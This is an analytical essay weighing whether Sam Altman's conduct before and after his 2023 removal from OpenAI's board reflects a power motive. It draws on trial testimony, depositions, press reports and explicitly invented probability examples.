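At trial, for example, Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of its main model, in November 2023 without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, and that Altman told the directors it did not need one. Murati said Altman told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "no".

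Murati's complaint is the most damaging of those about information, because she was a senior executive describing under oath something Altman had told her directly. It is also harder to explain innocently than an omission, since Altman might have misunderstood the lawyers but can't simply have forgotten to mention something. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, told the jury that a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove the facts.

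Even so, a false statement made to speed up a release is evidence of impatience with a particular check. The evidence of a power motive would be stronger if Altman had misled people in the same way when no deadline was near.

### Sutskever's memo and Murati's complaints

The best-known document in the case against Altman is a memo that Sutskever wrote for the three outside directors in 2023. On its first page, Sutskever accuses Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of turning them against each other. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever confirmed under oath in October 2025 that he had held this view and had thought the board should dismiss Altman. He withheld the memo from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

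Accounts differ on the length of Sutskever's memo to the board about Altman. The lawyers in the deposition describe it as 52 pages long, while Zvi, following The New Yorker, mentions seventy pages of messages about both Altman and Brockman. The larger figure probably includes a separate memo Sutskever sent the board criticising Brockman.

Sutskever's memo on Altman has a section titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", which refers to Jason Kwon, an OpenAI lawyer, and the Deployment Safety Board. Mira Murati later made the same kind of complaint in court. Another section, "Pitting People Against Each Other", describes conflicts among senior staff, including one between Murati and Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded the rival company Anthropic. A third is titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". Sutskever also wrote that Altman had told him and another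 researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

Much of this came from Murati, including, Sutskever testified, most or all of the screenshots. She was also his only source for the claim that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to lead, had pushed Altman out for "creating chaos" and setting people against each other. She had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, whom Sutskever never asked about it. Sutskever also did not speak to Kwon about the safety review, or to Diane Yoon, whom the memo places at the meetings about Murati's feedback. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending GPT-4 Turbo to the safety board, Sutskever said he had thought he knew, but only through "secondhand knowledge".

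Sutskever's memo therefore adds little independent support to Murati's complaints. It is better evidence where he describes what Altman said to him, as in the dispute involving Pachocki. He had also been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and people who have already reached a conclusion tend to notice what fits it. In his favour, he said he had learned no facts since then that changed his view. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying for his lawyers, which gave him some reason to soften his account.

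Apart from the false claim about legal clearance, Murati's complaints were more about disorder among executives than about dangerous technology. In her deposition, she agreed that Altman had undermined her as chief technology officer and had set executives against one another. Asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she replied, "Not always." TechCrunch likewise reports that she and Sutskever complained about Altman's "conflict-averse" management.

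### Amodei's notes and other early disputes

Dario Amodei's account is better corroboration because it covers earlier events. Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI until 2020, when he left to found Anthropic. The New Yorker obtained notes in which he wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." According to the magazine, he and Sutskever were never close friends but came to similar conclusions.

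The most specific dispute concerns Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019. In the merge-and-assist clause of its charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with another organisation and start helping it if that organisation came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this clause at the top, and Altman agreed to protect it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. He confronted Altman, who denied it existed. Amodei read the provision aloud and got a colleague to confirm it to Altman. Altman says he does not remember this.

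If Amodei remembers it correctly, Altman either lied or did not know what was in a major contract. Denying a written provision to someone who has the text in front of him is unlikely to work, so a reflexive denial or inattention is more likely than a plan. The provision also gave power to Microsoft, not to Altman. He let an investor limit what OpenAI could do in return for money, which would have been a large sacrifice for a leader who cared above all about freedom from others' control.

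A later entry in Amodei's notes has more to do with power. Altman summoned Dario and Daniela Amodei and told them he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela Amodei brought in the executive, who denied having said anything. Another person, whom the magazine does not name, said Altman then denied making the accusation. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior". In either version he saw critics as rivals, though a leader with no special love of power might do the same if he believed colleagues were organising against him. Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, so he has reason to think badly of Altman, but he wrote the notes long before the trial.

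The same article describes a private agreement that is harder to interpret. When Altman became chief executive, he agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary. All three men confirm the pact existed, but Altman disputes that he offered it in exchange for the job. Brockman said it was informal, that Altman had proposed it, and that it was "purely altruistic". The directors were alarmed when they found out, because their chief executive had in effect chosen his own supervisors.

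Altman's promise to step down if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to is some evidence against a strong power motive. It is weak evidence if he needed their support to become CEO, a post Musk also wanted. The promise was also informal, and it would not have bound him in November 2023, because Brockman never joined Sutskever in asking him to leave.

Another dispute from this period concerns the board's records. Holden Karnofsky, then a director, objected to the capped-profit structure because he thought it undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it. After a lawyer for the board warned that his dissent might invite an investigation, the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says that several employees remember him abstaining. Altering the vote would be a serious failure of board oversight, but nothing in this account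 shows that Altman ordered it.

### How one board seat could change the majority

By autumn 2023, Altman's critics on the board were in a much stronger position than in January. The board had shrunk from nine members to six after Zilis and two others left, and the remaining directors had not filled their seats. The four directors who eventually dismissed Altman were a majority of six but would have been one vote short on a board of nine. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting for a time when "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", and that a run of departures had created it.

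A six-member board could also deadlock. If the three employees voted one way and the three outsiders another, neither group could elect a new director. Whichever group gained one seat could then choose who filled the rest.

In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman asked to speak to her about it. She testified that he was worried about the content at a time when the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. She was harsher on the podcast, saying that Altman then "started lying to other board members" to force her out.

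Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had at most three of the four votes needed to remove Toner, so Altman also needed D'Angelo or McCauley. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* quotes a New York Times report, citing people with knowledge of the conversations, that Altman told other directors McCauley wanted Toner removed. When they asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". If the report is accurate, Altman falsely claimed to have the fourth vote he needed.

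The table shows what Toner's departure could have changed, assuming that Brockman always votes with Altman, that D'Angelo and McCauley vote against him, and that the majority rule in the 2016 bylaws still applies.

| Board | Votes needed | If Sutskever opposes Altman | If Sutskever supports Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six directors, including Toner | 4 | 4 against Altman, enough to remove him | 3 for Altman, one short of a majority |
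| Five directors, after Toner's removal | 3 | 3 against Altman, still enough | 3 for Altman, enough to elect new directors |
| Six directors, with an ally of Altman in Toner's seat | 4 | 3 against Altman, one short | 4 for Altman, enough to elect or remove directors |

If Toner had been removed, Altman could, with Sutskever's support, have filled her seat. The remaining critics could not then have dismissed him, even if Sutskever changed sides. Removing Toner would not have been enough to protect Altman if Sutskever had already turned against him.

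Altman may not have worked any of this out. He had an ordinary reason to be angry, because Toner, a director, had publicly praised a competitor during a government investigation. Sutskever, who wanted Altman gone, called the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" and testified that he had at one point expressed support for removing Toner or asking her to leave. Wanting her off the board is therefore not strong evidence of a power motive, but deceiving the other directors to get her removed is.

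The evidence of deception is weaker than its prominence suggests. The Wall Street Journal, also citing unnamed people, reported only that Altman "left a misleading perception" of another board member's opinion. The blog post points out that Toner is the only named person who has accused him of lying to get rid of her, and that she and McCauley may be the anonymous sources. Altman responded that he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection.

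The timing supports the critics' case. Toner said Altman tried to remove her from the board in late October, when the directors were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him. They kept those discussions from him, and no evidence has emerged that he knew about them. If he didn't, he was not trying to protect himself from dismissal.

### Power, people-pleasing or haste

In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow and Marantz described many small episodes that persuaded people only when taken together, and said they found no single decisive act. Farrow said Altman's critics disagree about what the episodes mean. Some call him Machiavellian, while others see dysfunctional management that would worry even an investor who cared only about profit. Farrow leans towards a milder explanation, that Altman has long been a people-pleaser who tells different groups what they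 want to hear. He said Altman now talks about this tendency as a problem.

These explanations predict different patterns of dishonesty. Someone who wants power would mislead people mainly when the truth would reduce his influence. A people-pleaser would mislead them whenever the truth would cause an awkward conversation, even if he gains nothing and his listeners will soon compare what he told them. Haste and disorganisation would produce omissions and careless mistakes, some of which hurt the leader himself.

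Much of the evidence fits people-pleasing. According to The New Yorker, Altman allegedly offered the same job to two people and gave contradictory accounts of who would appear on a live stream. Colleagues thought he had claimed to be a champion table tennis player, then found he was among the worst in the office. (Altman says it was probably a joke.) In his memo, Sutskever criticises Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's demand to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman dismissed. A leader intent on control would have had good reason to refuse at once, although he might keep ambitious subordinates in suspense so they all depended on him.

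Haste or poor organisation explains the ChatGPT and startup fund episodes at least as well as a desire for power does. Three other allegations are harder to explain that way: the retaliation against Murati, the accusation of a coup, and the attempt to remove Toner by deception. People-pleasers normally try to placate their critics rather than punish or remove them. But Altman disputes two of these accounts, and the third reached the directors in a memo whose author had not spoken to the other person at the meetings.

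The alternative explanation, conflict aversion, greatly weakens the evidence in the earlier worked example. There, withholding information raised the estimated probability of a power motive from 30% to about 59%, because half of the leaders with the motive withheld it and only 15% of the others did. If the leaders without the motive were instead all strongly averse to conflict, and 40% of them withheld information, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.25 and the estimate would rise from 30% to about 35%. These figures are also invented, but the comparison is fair because even Altman's critics describe him as someone who avoids conflict.

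A person can both want to please people and want power. An unnamed board member told The New Yorker that Altman combined a strong wish to be liked with "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving people, a combination the member considered extremely rare. Zvi replied that it is fairly common, since telling people what they want to hear is a good way to get them to do what you want. If he is right, people-pleasing is weaker evidence against a power motive than it first seems.

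Sutskever testified that whoever ends up in charge of artificial general intelligence will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that choosing such a person is like choosing between politicians. This would justify a starting estimate above 30% for Altman, but also for his rivals, so it would not show that he wanted power more than they did.

Some critics make arguments that do not depend on Altman's motive. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus asks whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive biological or cyber attack. His argument holds equally well if Altman is merely unreliable, and so does the directors' complaint.

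The conversations of October 2023 are the most important part of the directors' complaint for the narrower claim about power. Several directors reportedly compared what Altman had told each of them about Toner. If their accounts show that he invented McCauley's support for removing her, he was deceiving his own supervisors to change the board's membership, which neither haste nor a dislike of conflict explains well. The case for a power motive loses its best evidence if the accounts show only that he exaggerated a colleague's annoyance.

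## The case that he was protecting the mission from a failing board

A leader who believed the directors were about to wreck OpenAI would have fought them whether or not he enjoyed power. When he testified in May 2026, Altman called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said that after giving years of his life to the company he "was watching it about to be destroyed", according to Quartz. He also said the board had given him little explanation beyond the charge that he had not been forthcoming.

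Altman's defenders can make a good argument that his return saved nonprofit control, which the directors who dismissed him had nearly ended. OpenAI exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and it can do little about that without people who know how to build it. By 20 November nearly all of those people were threatening to leave. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports Nadella's testimony that Microsoft had made plans to hire Altman and other staff if necessary. If they had left, many of them would have built the same technology at an ordinary company with no charity controlling it. The nonprofit would have kept its charter and its removal rights, but it would have had hardly anything left to govern.

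Sutskever is the best witness for this argument because he had wanted Altman gone. He testified that he signed the staff letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported. He said in his deposition that he was not concerned that weekend about losing his equity, though that answer calls for some caution because by the time of the trial he put his stake at about $7 billion. Still, he supported Altman's return even though he thought Altman was a habitual liar and did not want him to be powerful. Someone could therefore want Altman back purely for the company's sake, and Altman himself may have wanted to return for the same reason.

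### Altman's account of his motives

Altman's fullest written account of the dismissal is *Reflections*, a post from January 2025. He called the affair "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He complained that nobody on his side could get satisfactory answers about what had happened or why, and said he had learned the value of a board with "diverse viewpoints and broad experience". The post also shows how hard it is to separate the motives, since he recalled that the founders wanted to make AI broadly beneficial and were "excited to try to make our mark on history".

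Altman was less composed in a Bloomberg interview from the same week. Zvi's *OpenAI #10* quotes him as saying that two directors called on the Saturday to discuss his return, and that he was "supermad" and refused. He said he then agreed because he cared about OpenAI, but only if the whole board resigned. At the time, this felt to him "like a just thing to ask for", though he said he now wished he had gone about it differently. Some of what he demanded may reflect anger at unfair treatment rather than ambition or devotion to the mission.

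In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and he responded with a post about power. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that AI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". By the ring he meant the "totalizing philosophy" of wanting to be the one who controls artificial general intelligence. His solution was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), he also wanted OpenAI to have a voice "but not to have all the power", and admitted that he was conflict-averse and had handled the old board badly.

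Two weeks later Altman (2026) signed *Our principles*, a statement for the company. In it he promised to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few" and wrote that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone. He added that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny". The statement appeared on 26 April, the day before the trial opened, when he had an obvious reason to seem uninterested in control. None of its five principles covers who may dismiss the chief executive.

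Altman made a more specific commitment in an interview with Fortune that September. Sataua (2026) reports in *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern* that he defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure", saying the company must be able to act against its shareholders' interests. He said that if safety required a slowdown, he would tell investors the decision was "extremely against your financial interest right now", and that the choice would not be hard. He also recalled that as head of Y Combinator he could "at best" govern the startups it had invested in, and never rule them.

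A structure that lets OpenAI overrule its shareholders serves the mission only if somebody can also overrule the chief executive. Otherwise it just frees him from another group that might object. Before the dismissal, the nonprofit's directors were the people who could overrule him, so the argument for his resistance depends on showing that those directors were failing.

### How the directors went about it

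Much of the evidence against the board comes from Sutskever's deposition. He had considered removing Altman for a year, but he rejected the word "planning" because removal "didn't seem feasible" for most of that time. He had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023 before he took his concerns to Toner. One of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, then asked him for his memo on Altman, with screenshots. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. The directors acted without giving Altman a chance to answer the memo.

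The directors may not have checked the memo much either. It named colleagues they might want to interview, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had spoken to them and had never discussed it with the other directors. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. He called the procedure as a whole "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience in board matters. He had also seriously misjudged the staff, whom he expected not to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

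One director had privately wanted a change for a year, and four directors then made the decision in a hurry. The deposition does not support the claim, sometimes made by Altman's defenders, that the board plotted for a year. The hurry is the more useful fact for Altman's case, because a careful inquiry, even a secret one, could at least have produced reasons that the directors were ready to defend in public.

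The directors explained almost nothing about Altman's dismissal. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives gave them thirty minutes to explain it or resign, or else the executive team would quit. Microsoft could not get a clear account either. Nadella testified that he had asked the board for clarity. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said that Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI. Musk's lawyer called Nadella instrumental in bringing Altman back.

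At one meeting that weekend, the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent with the mission. As a statement about a charity, the remark is correct, because an organisation whose purpose is to benefit humanity could in principle have to close a company that endangered humanity. But it convinced many employees that the board was failing. Sutskever accepted that he could imagine such extreme circumstances, but said that destroying OpenAI in November 2023 would "definitely" not have been consistent with its mission. Even Altman later told Bloomberg that the remark was "what courage of convictions actually looks like", and that the old board had acted from "misplaced but genuine conviction".

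The directors' talks with Anthropic probably hurt their case more. Sutskever said that on the Saturday or Sunday the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had proposed it. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board and were excited about the idea, but they raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner.

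Employees would have seen this as handing the company to a competitor whose founders had left after quarrelling with Altman. A director could cite the merge-and-assist clause in OpenAI's charter, but it applied only if the other organisation was close to artificial general intelligence, and nothing in Sutskever's account suggests the directors thought Anthropic was. The idea seems to have been a way out of a crisis the directors had not planned for.

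The merger talks, the disappearing email and the unchecked memo weaken the claim that the directors were careful guardians of OpenAI. They do less to explain why Altman fought, because no evidence has emerged that he knew about them when he began negotiating his return. He did know that the directors had dismissed him without warning and would not tell him why. His judgement that they were incompetent must have rested mainly on that and on his earlier dealings with them.

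### Why the directors kept it secret

The directors defend their secrecy by saying that a warning would have made the dismissal impossible. Sutskever's fear of this was reasonable given the vote count alone, because Altman needed to win back only one of the four directors. Sutskever himself changed sides within three days.

The directors' secrecy helped to cause the outcome they feared. They had not prepared the staff or Microsoft for Altman's dismissal, and they had no explanation ready that might have kept either on their side. A board that dismissed a popular and entirely honest chief executive in the same way might well have faced the same revolt, so Altman's quick return does not prove that the directors had judged him correctly.

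Secrecy before the vote is also easier to defend than silence after it. Once Altman was out, advance warning could no longer help him prevent the dismissal, so the directors needed another reason to withhold their evidence. Zvi thinks they stayed silent because they had legal and other fears and did not want to destroy OpenAI. Toner's account gives some support to the claim about fears. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports her saying that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an intimidation tactic. She also said that the dismissal was meant to strengthen OpenAI.

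Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, argues that the directors showed good faith by giving way rather than letting the company dissolve. This is a fair answer to the charge that they meant to destroy the company, but it does not show that they were competent.

Their other defence is that the structure existed to let the board dismiss the chief executive, since nobody else could. Bret Taylor, the chairman of the new board, answered Toner's criticisms in 2024 by citing a law firm's inquiry. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reports that the inquiry concluded the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. If so, no emergency required the directors to act so fast. But Toner and McCauley complained that they could not trust what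 Altman told them, and a board may dismiss a chief executive for that without waiting for a disaster.

At the trial Sutskever said that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure," a principle that would justify overriding the directors. Wang quotes it in a report about whether OpenAI had ever promised to remain a nonprofit, so Sutskever may not have been thinking of the board. The principle is hard to apply to the board because the structure existed to decide who would have the last word when people disagreed about the mission. In November 2023 the directors and Altman both said they were serving the mission. If it outranks the structure whenever a capable leader says so, the directors can never enforce it against him.

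### The promise to resign

Altman's private promise to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both asked is the best evidence that he once wanted someone to be able to remove him. In a passage Zvi quotes from the New Yorker article, Brockman said that he and Sutskever objected but Altman insisted because "it was important to him".

The pact left the board's power intact. Its members could still dismiss Altman without consulting Brockman or Sutskever, so formally the pact only added another way for him to lose his job. Unlike the outside directors, the two men understood the technology and saw him at work every day, so a leader who worried about his own judgement might sensibly have chosen them to check it.

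Altman had also chosen two people who reported to him, and either could block his removal by saying no. The pact would therefore have worked only after he had lost the confidence of both his closest colleagues, when staying would have been difficult anyway. Sutskever seems to have expected little from it by 2023. When he wanted Altman out, he went to the outside directors, and he criticised Brockman to them as well. Zvi remarks that everyone now knows how little such an informal agreement is worth.

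Whether the pact was a check or a way around the board depends mostly on why the other directors did not know about it. A promise the whole board knew about would have been harder to break, so a leader who wanted it to bind him had good reason to tell them. Keeping it private let Altman decide for himself whose judgement counted. But the three colleagues may simply not have thought to report an informal promise that two of them had considered unnecessary. The pact suggests that Altman accepted the idea of removal, at least by people he had picked, but it is much weaker evidence that he accepted removal by anyone else.

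### When conviction requires control

Proof that Altman sincerely believed in the mission would not rule out a power motive, because a person can have both. The invented figures from the earlier example illustrate how much sincerity should matter.

That example had 1,000 leaders, of whom 300 had a strong power motive. Suppose that 60% of the leaders with the motive, and 60% of those without it, believe the directors are endangering the mission. Leaders who have the motive, the belief, or both contest a dismissal with probability 0.9, and those who have neither do so with probability 0.4. Then 270 of the 300 with the motive and 490 of the 700 without it contest a dismissal, the same numbers as before.

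| Leaders who contest a dismissal | With the power motive | Without it | Share with the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who believe the mission is in danger | 162 | 378 | 30% |
| Those who do not | 108 | 112 | about 49% |
| All | 270 | 490 | about 36% |

Proof that a leader sincerely believed in the danger returns the estimate to 30%. The fight no longer counts as evidence of a power motive, but his sincerity gives no reason to think that he dislikes power. Proof that he did not believe in the danger would raise the estimate to about 49%. The calculation also assumes that this belief is equally common in both groups, which may be too generous, because people who like being in charge may find it easy to believe that everything depends on them. If 80% of the leaders with the power motive held the belief, instead of 60%, the estimate for a sincere leader who fights would be about 36%.

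Conviction can also lead a leader who does not love power to demand control. He may think that artificial general intelligence will decide humanity's future, that he will handle it better than anyone likely to replace him, and that the directors do not understand it. If he is sure of all this, he should resist removal, and resist harder the more he thinks is at stake. He need not have a power motive, because he wants only as much control as his other aims require, even though they require nearly all of it.

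Altman has described this pattern in Musk. He testified that Musk trusted only himself to make important decisions that were right but not obviously so to others, and that Musk's demands for control in 2017 made him "extremely uncomfortable". He also said that in his experience with startups, leaders rarely give up power over a successful company. The "ring of power" post describes the same danger, since people who want to be the one to control AI may well believe they would use it for good.

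Altman testified that nobody should control artificial general intelligence alone, however good their intentions. By that standard, his own good intentions cannot justify escaping supervision, though they could justify replacing a bad board with a better one that had the same power to dismiss him. Zvi makes a related objection when he asks why Altman thinks he has earned the trust that his plans for even more powerful AI would require.

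### What conviction predicts

A leader may fight for his job out of conviction or ambition. These motives are easier to distinguish when the mission would benefit from his giving up some authority. We would then expect a leader acting from conviction to accept the loss, and an ambitious one to keep his authority while still praising the mission.

Altman's finances do little to show whether he was protecting the mission or seeking power. He told the court that he had given the nonprofit $3.75 million at the start and had passed equity interests worth "a multiple of that" to early employees, according to Bloomberg Government. He has said that he holds no direct stake in OpenAI, only an indirect one through Y Combinator. This is decent evidence against greed, but someone who cared only about power might also give up money to get it. His resistance to Musk in 2017 is ambiguous too, because he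 would have resisted whether he believed in shared control or wanted the top job himself.

Altman's treatment of directors he disliked is more informative. In the Bloomberg interview he said he had objected to several directors' "conflicts or otherwise problematic behavior", and that they were unhappy with "the way that I tried to get them off the board". A leader devoted to the mission could well want to remove a director with a conflict of interest, but would normally take the conflict to the full board, the body that could judge it. Altman denied being "sneaky" and said the directors "did not understand the full picture" because he was moving fast. At trial he blamed "misunderstandings" and said he had not been trying to deceive the board. Devotion to the mission might explain why he wanted the directors removed, but it doesn't explain why they lacked the full picture.

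A leader who is convinced that safety matters is also likely to spend money on it that could go elsewhere. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, to work out how to keep very advanced AI under control. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that the real share was between 1% and 2%. When Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, complained, Murati told him that the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers also believed that OpenAI kept the better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

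The broken promise counts against the idea that Altman put safety research first, but less so against the idea that he was pursuing his own version of the mission. He told Bloomberg that the only way to deal with the risks is "to ship product and learn", and someone who believes that will see a safety review or a cautious director as an obstacle to safety as well as to business. Part of his conflict with the board may have come from a sincere disagreement about this.

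Support for outside limits would be better evidence, because laws bind a chief executive even when his own board cannot. According to Zvi's summary of a New Yorker article, OpenAI quietly lobbied against bills whose provisions largely matched what Altman had publicly requested. That is hard to reconcile with his wish for democratic control, though a company can oppose a bill because it is badly drafted. In September 2026 he said that the leading AI companies would probably reach a collective agreement on safety, and that it was an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to sell shares to the public. As he says, delaying the sale gives up easy money for the sake of caution, but it also postpones questioning by public shareholders. Accepting an agreement that let outsiders halt OpenAI's work would be a clearer sacrifice.

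The conviction explanation also predicts how Altman would have behaved during the five days. The destruction he feared would have come from the staff leaving. If he cared most about the company, he should have urged them to stay even if he could not come back, unless he thought the company was no use without him. If he cared most about his position, he had reason to let their threat to leave stand, because it was his best means of returning. But this comparison is informative only if the staff would have listened to him, and employees with their own reasons to want him back might have threatened to leave whatever he said.

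## The case that staff and investors decided the outcome

After the directors removed Altman, he had no vote at OpenAI and needed staff and investors to change the board's mind. Both groups had a great deal to lose. On this account, they would have forced his return whatever his reasons for wanting the job, so his return is weak evidence about his motives.

His only choice then was whether to accept. Suppose 95% of leaders with a power motive would return if staff and investors forced the board to take them back, and 85% of leaders without one would do the same. (These figures are invented too.) The likelihood ratio is about 1.12, which raises the earlier 30% estimate to 32%.

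### What the staff signed

OpenAI's staff wrote to the directors on Monday 20 November, demanding that they resign and bring back both Altman and Brockman. "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI," they wrote. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* also quotes their complaint that the board had replaced Murati as interim chief executive within two days, although the remaining executives had worked "around the clock" for a settlement.

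About 500 people signed the letter at first, and more than 700 had signed by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at 747 by the end of the day. Another count was 745, and either figure is about 97% of the 770 employees. Associated Press (2023) obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

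Signing the staff letter on Monday did not commit anyone to resign. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* quotes the staff as writing that they "may choose to" resign, so a signature is weak evidence of what that person would have done. The three senior researchers who resigned on the Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, gave much better evidence of loyalty.

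### Why they signed

Some signatories were plainly loyal to Altman and Brockman. Noam Brown, a research scientist, wrote on X that the staff were united and that unless the two men came back "there will be no OpenAI left to govern". But even this is partly a prediction, and someone could agree with it without feeling loyal to either man.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, is the clearest case of a signatory moved by fear. She told the jury at the Musk trial that she signed the letter, which threatened a move to Microsoft, only because she thought the staff would end up there without Altman. She expected Microsoft to care even less about safety. At the time, she believed that Altman's return was "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate". Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, and she had left OpenAI after it dissolved her team, so she had no obvious reason to help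 Altman by exaggerating how reluctantly she had supported him.

Fear of an exodus reinforces itself. An employee who would have no need to sign if she expected everyone else to stay has a strong reason to sign, to save the company, if she expects 500 colleagues to leave. Her signature then makes the exodus look more likely to the next person. Nearly the whole staff could sign this way even if only a minority initially wanted Altman back for his own sake.

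Many of them also had money at stake. OpenAI was in the middle of a tender offer, which lets employees sell their shares to outside investors. Thrive Capital, a venture firm run by Josh Kushner, was leading the purchase at a valuation of $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the offer was due to end in early December, that no money had yet changed hands, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. After he returned, The Information reported that the deal was back on track and that the buyers would take up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. Divided equally among 770 people, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each, though the real division was certainly unequal and some of the sellers were investors.

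Moving to Microsoft would not have protected this money. Wccftech, summarising accounts from staff, reports that Microsoft's promise to match their pay was only verbal. One employee doubted it would make up for the equity they would lose, and another said that nobody wanted to work there. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) similarly describes employees who thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic. An employee who cared only about money would have signed the letter and hoped not to have to act on it.

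The tender offer explains the signatures well, but it also makes the threat to quit less believable. Staff did have other places to go. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, described Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, competing with Nadella to hire them. But most would have had to give up a large payment to carry out the threat on someone else's behalf. The directors could find out whether staff meant it only by refusing and seeing who left.

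Employees also faced pressure from colleagues to sign the letter. Farrow and Marantz report that people who hesitated received imploring calls and messages. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the superalignment team, did not sign. He agreed that the board should have resigned but disliked details of the letter, and he later said there was pressure to sign. OpenAI dismissed him the following year, officially for leaking information. He says the company questioned him beforehand about his team's loyalty and his actions during the crisis, but that the decisive reason for his dismissal was a security memo he had sent to the board.

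Self-protection explains the later staff signatures better than the early ones. The first 500 signers were defying the people who still ran the company. By the time the later ones signed, Altman's return looked likely and anyone holding out belonged to a small, conspicuous group, which had shrunk to about 25 people by the end. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi argues from Aschenbrenner's story that if those who refused to sign suffered for it, many others probably signed to protect themselves. He concludes that the claim of 95% support is "meaningless", which goes too far, because nobody signing in November 2023 could have known what would happen to Aschenbrenner in 2024.

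The staff's motives mattered little to the directors, who would have lost the same number of people whether employees left out of love for Altman or fear of being left behind.

### Why Sutskever changed sides

Sutskever's signature left the board with nobody inside OpenAI who would publicly defend its decision. He had written the memo against Altman, and he was the only remaining director who worked at the company. The board had four members once Altman and Brockman were off it, so Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could still outvote him three to one.

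Sutskever has explained his reversal in similar terms each time. In his deposition he said he felt that if Altman did not return, "then OpenAI would be destroyed". At the trial he called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary", the American football term for a desperate last throw, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). He said he had put his life into the company and did not want to see it destroyed. People close to Altman had also appealed to him. Farrow and Marantz write that Brockman's wife, Anna, approached him at the office and told him, "You're a good person—you can fix this."

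Sutskever did not take back his criticism. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports his testimony that no organisation can reach a grand goal when its executives lack correct information. He blamed the other directors for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good", in addition to the haste and inexperience he had described in his deposition. Of everyone who changed sides, his case best supports the idea that pressure decided the outcome.

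### Murati's part

Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, and the directors made her interim chief executive. She then spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages between Murati and Altman over 14 hours, from Sunday evening to Monday morning. Murati told Altman what the directors were saying, warned him that things looked "directionally very bad", and said she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". In the same exchange, Altman asked whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes.

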